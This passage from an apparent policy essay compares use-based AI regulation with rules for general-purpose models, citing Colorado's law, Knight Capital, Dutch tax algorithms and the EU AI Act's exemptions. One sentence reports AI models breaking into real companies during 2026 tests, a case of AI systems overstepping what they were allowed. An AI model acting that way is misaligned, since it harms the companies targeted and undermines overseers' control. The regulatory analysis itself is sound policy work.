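The 2019 definition misses the fewest harmful systems because it is so broad. Read literally, it includes the formula a shop uses to decide which customers get a discount voucher, so it would cover many harmless systems unless a law also considered how serious the decision is. Colorado's list of consequential decisions does that, but such a list doesn't cover software that crashes a market or a network without deciding anything about a particular person.

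Other rules can fill such gaps. Knight was already subject to an SEC rule, adopted in 2010, that required brokers with direct access to markets to have controls against mistaken orders, whether they used AI or a decades-old script. The rule covered the dangerous activity, but Knight still lost $460 million because it hadn't put adequate controls in place.

Regulators can also have trouble applying a use-based rule to software they have found. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) cites a news report that the Dutch regulator considered more than 50 of the tax administration's algorithms illegal. The tax administration called that conclusion exaggerated, because the regulator's letter only questioned whether the algorithms complied. There is no count of people harmed by these algorithms.

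### Systems without a fixed use

Use-based rules work best for software with one job, but a general-purpose model has many. Cavello and colleagues compare the two to a calculator and a computer. As a tool becomes more general, its developer has more trouble predicting how customers will use it, and more people share responsibility for the result.

Suppose a manager pastes 200 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best ten. Recruitment is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so this use of the chatbot is high-risk. The developer may not know about it, and the manager may not realise that any law applies. The AI Act can shift the developer's duties to a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. That is reasonable if the company builds recruitment products, but the manager has no access to the training data and couldn't check it for bias. The Act also has separate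 duties for general-purpose models, since a list of uses can't cover them adequately.

Harm can also occur before anyone deploys a system. The AI models that broke into real companies during tests in 2026 weren't screening job applicants or assessing benefit claims. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. This exemption makes much more sense for a recruitment model, which can't reject anyone until an employer uses it, than for an agent that can reach the internet from a laboratory. A company might also use a powerful model for months to write its own code and run its own research, neither of which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

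Finally, users can give a system a purpose its developer never intended, such as using a drug-discovery model to look for poisons. A person who does that won't register the new use. A lawmaker could add "designing weapons" to a list of regulated or banned uses, which would help punish offenders afterwards. But to prevent the harm, someone would have to know what the model can do before the wrong person gets it.
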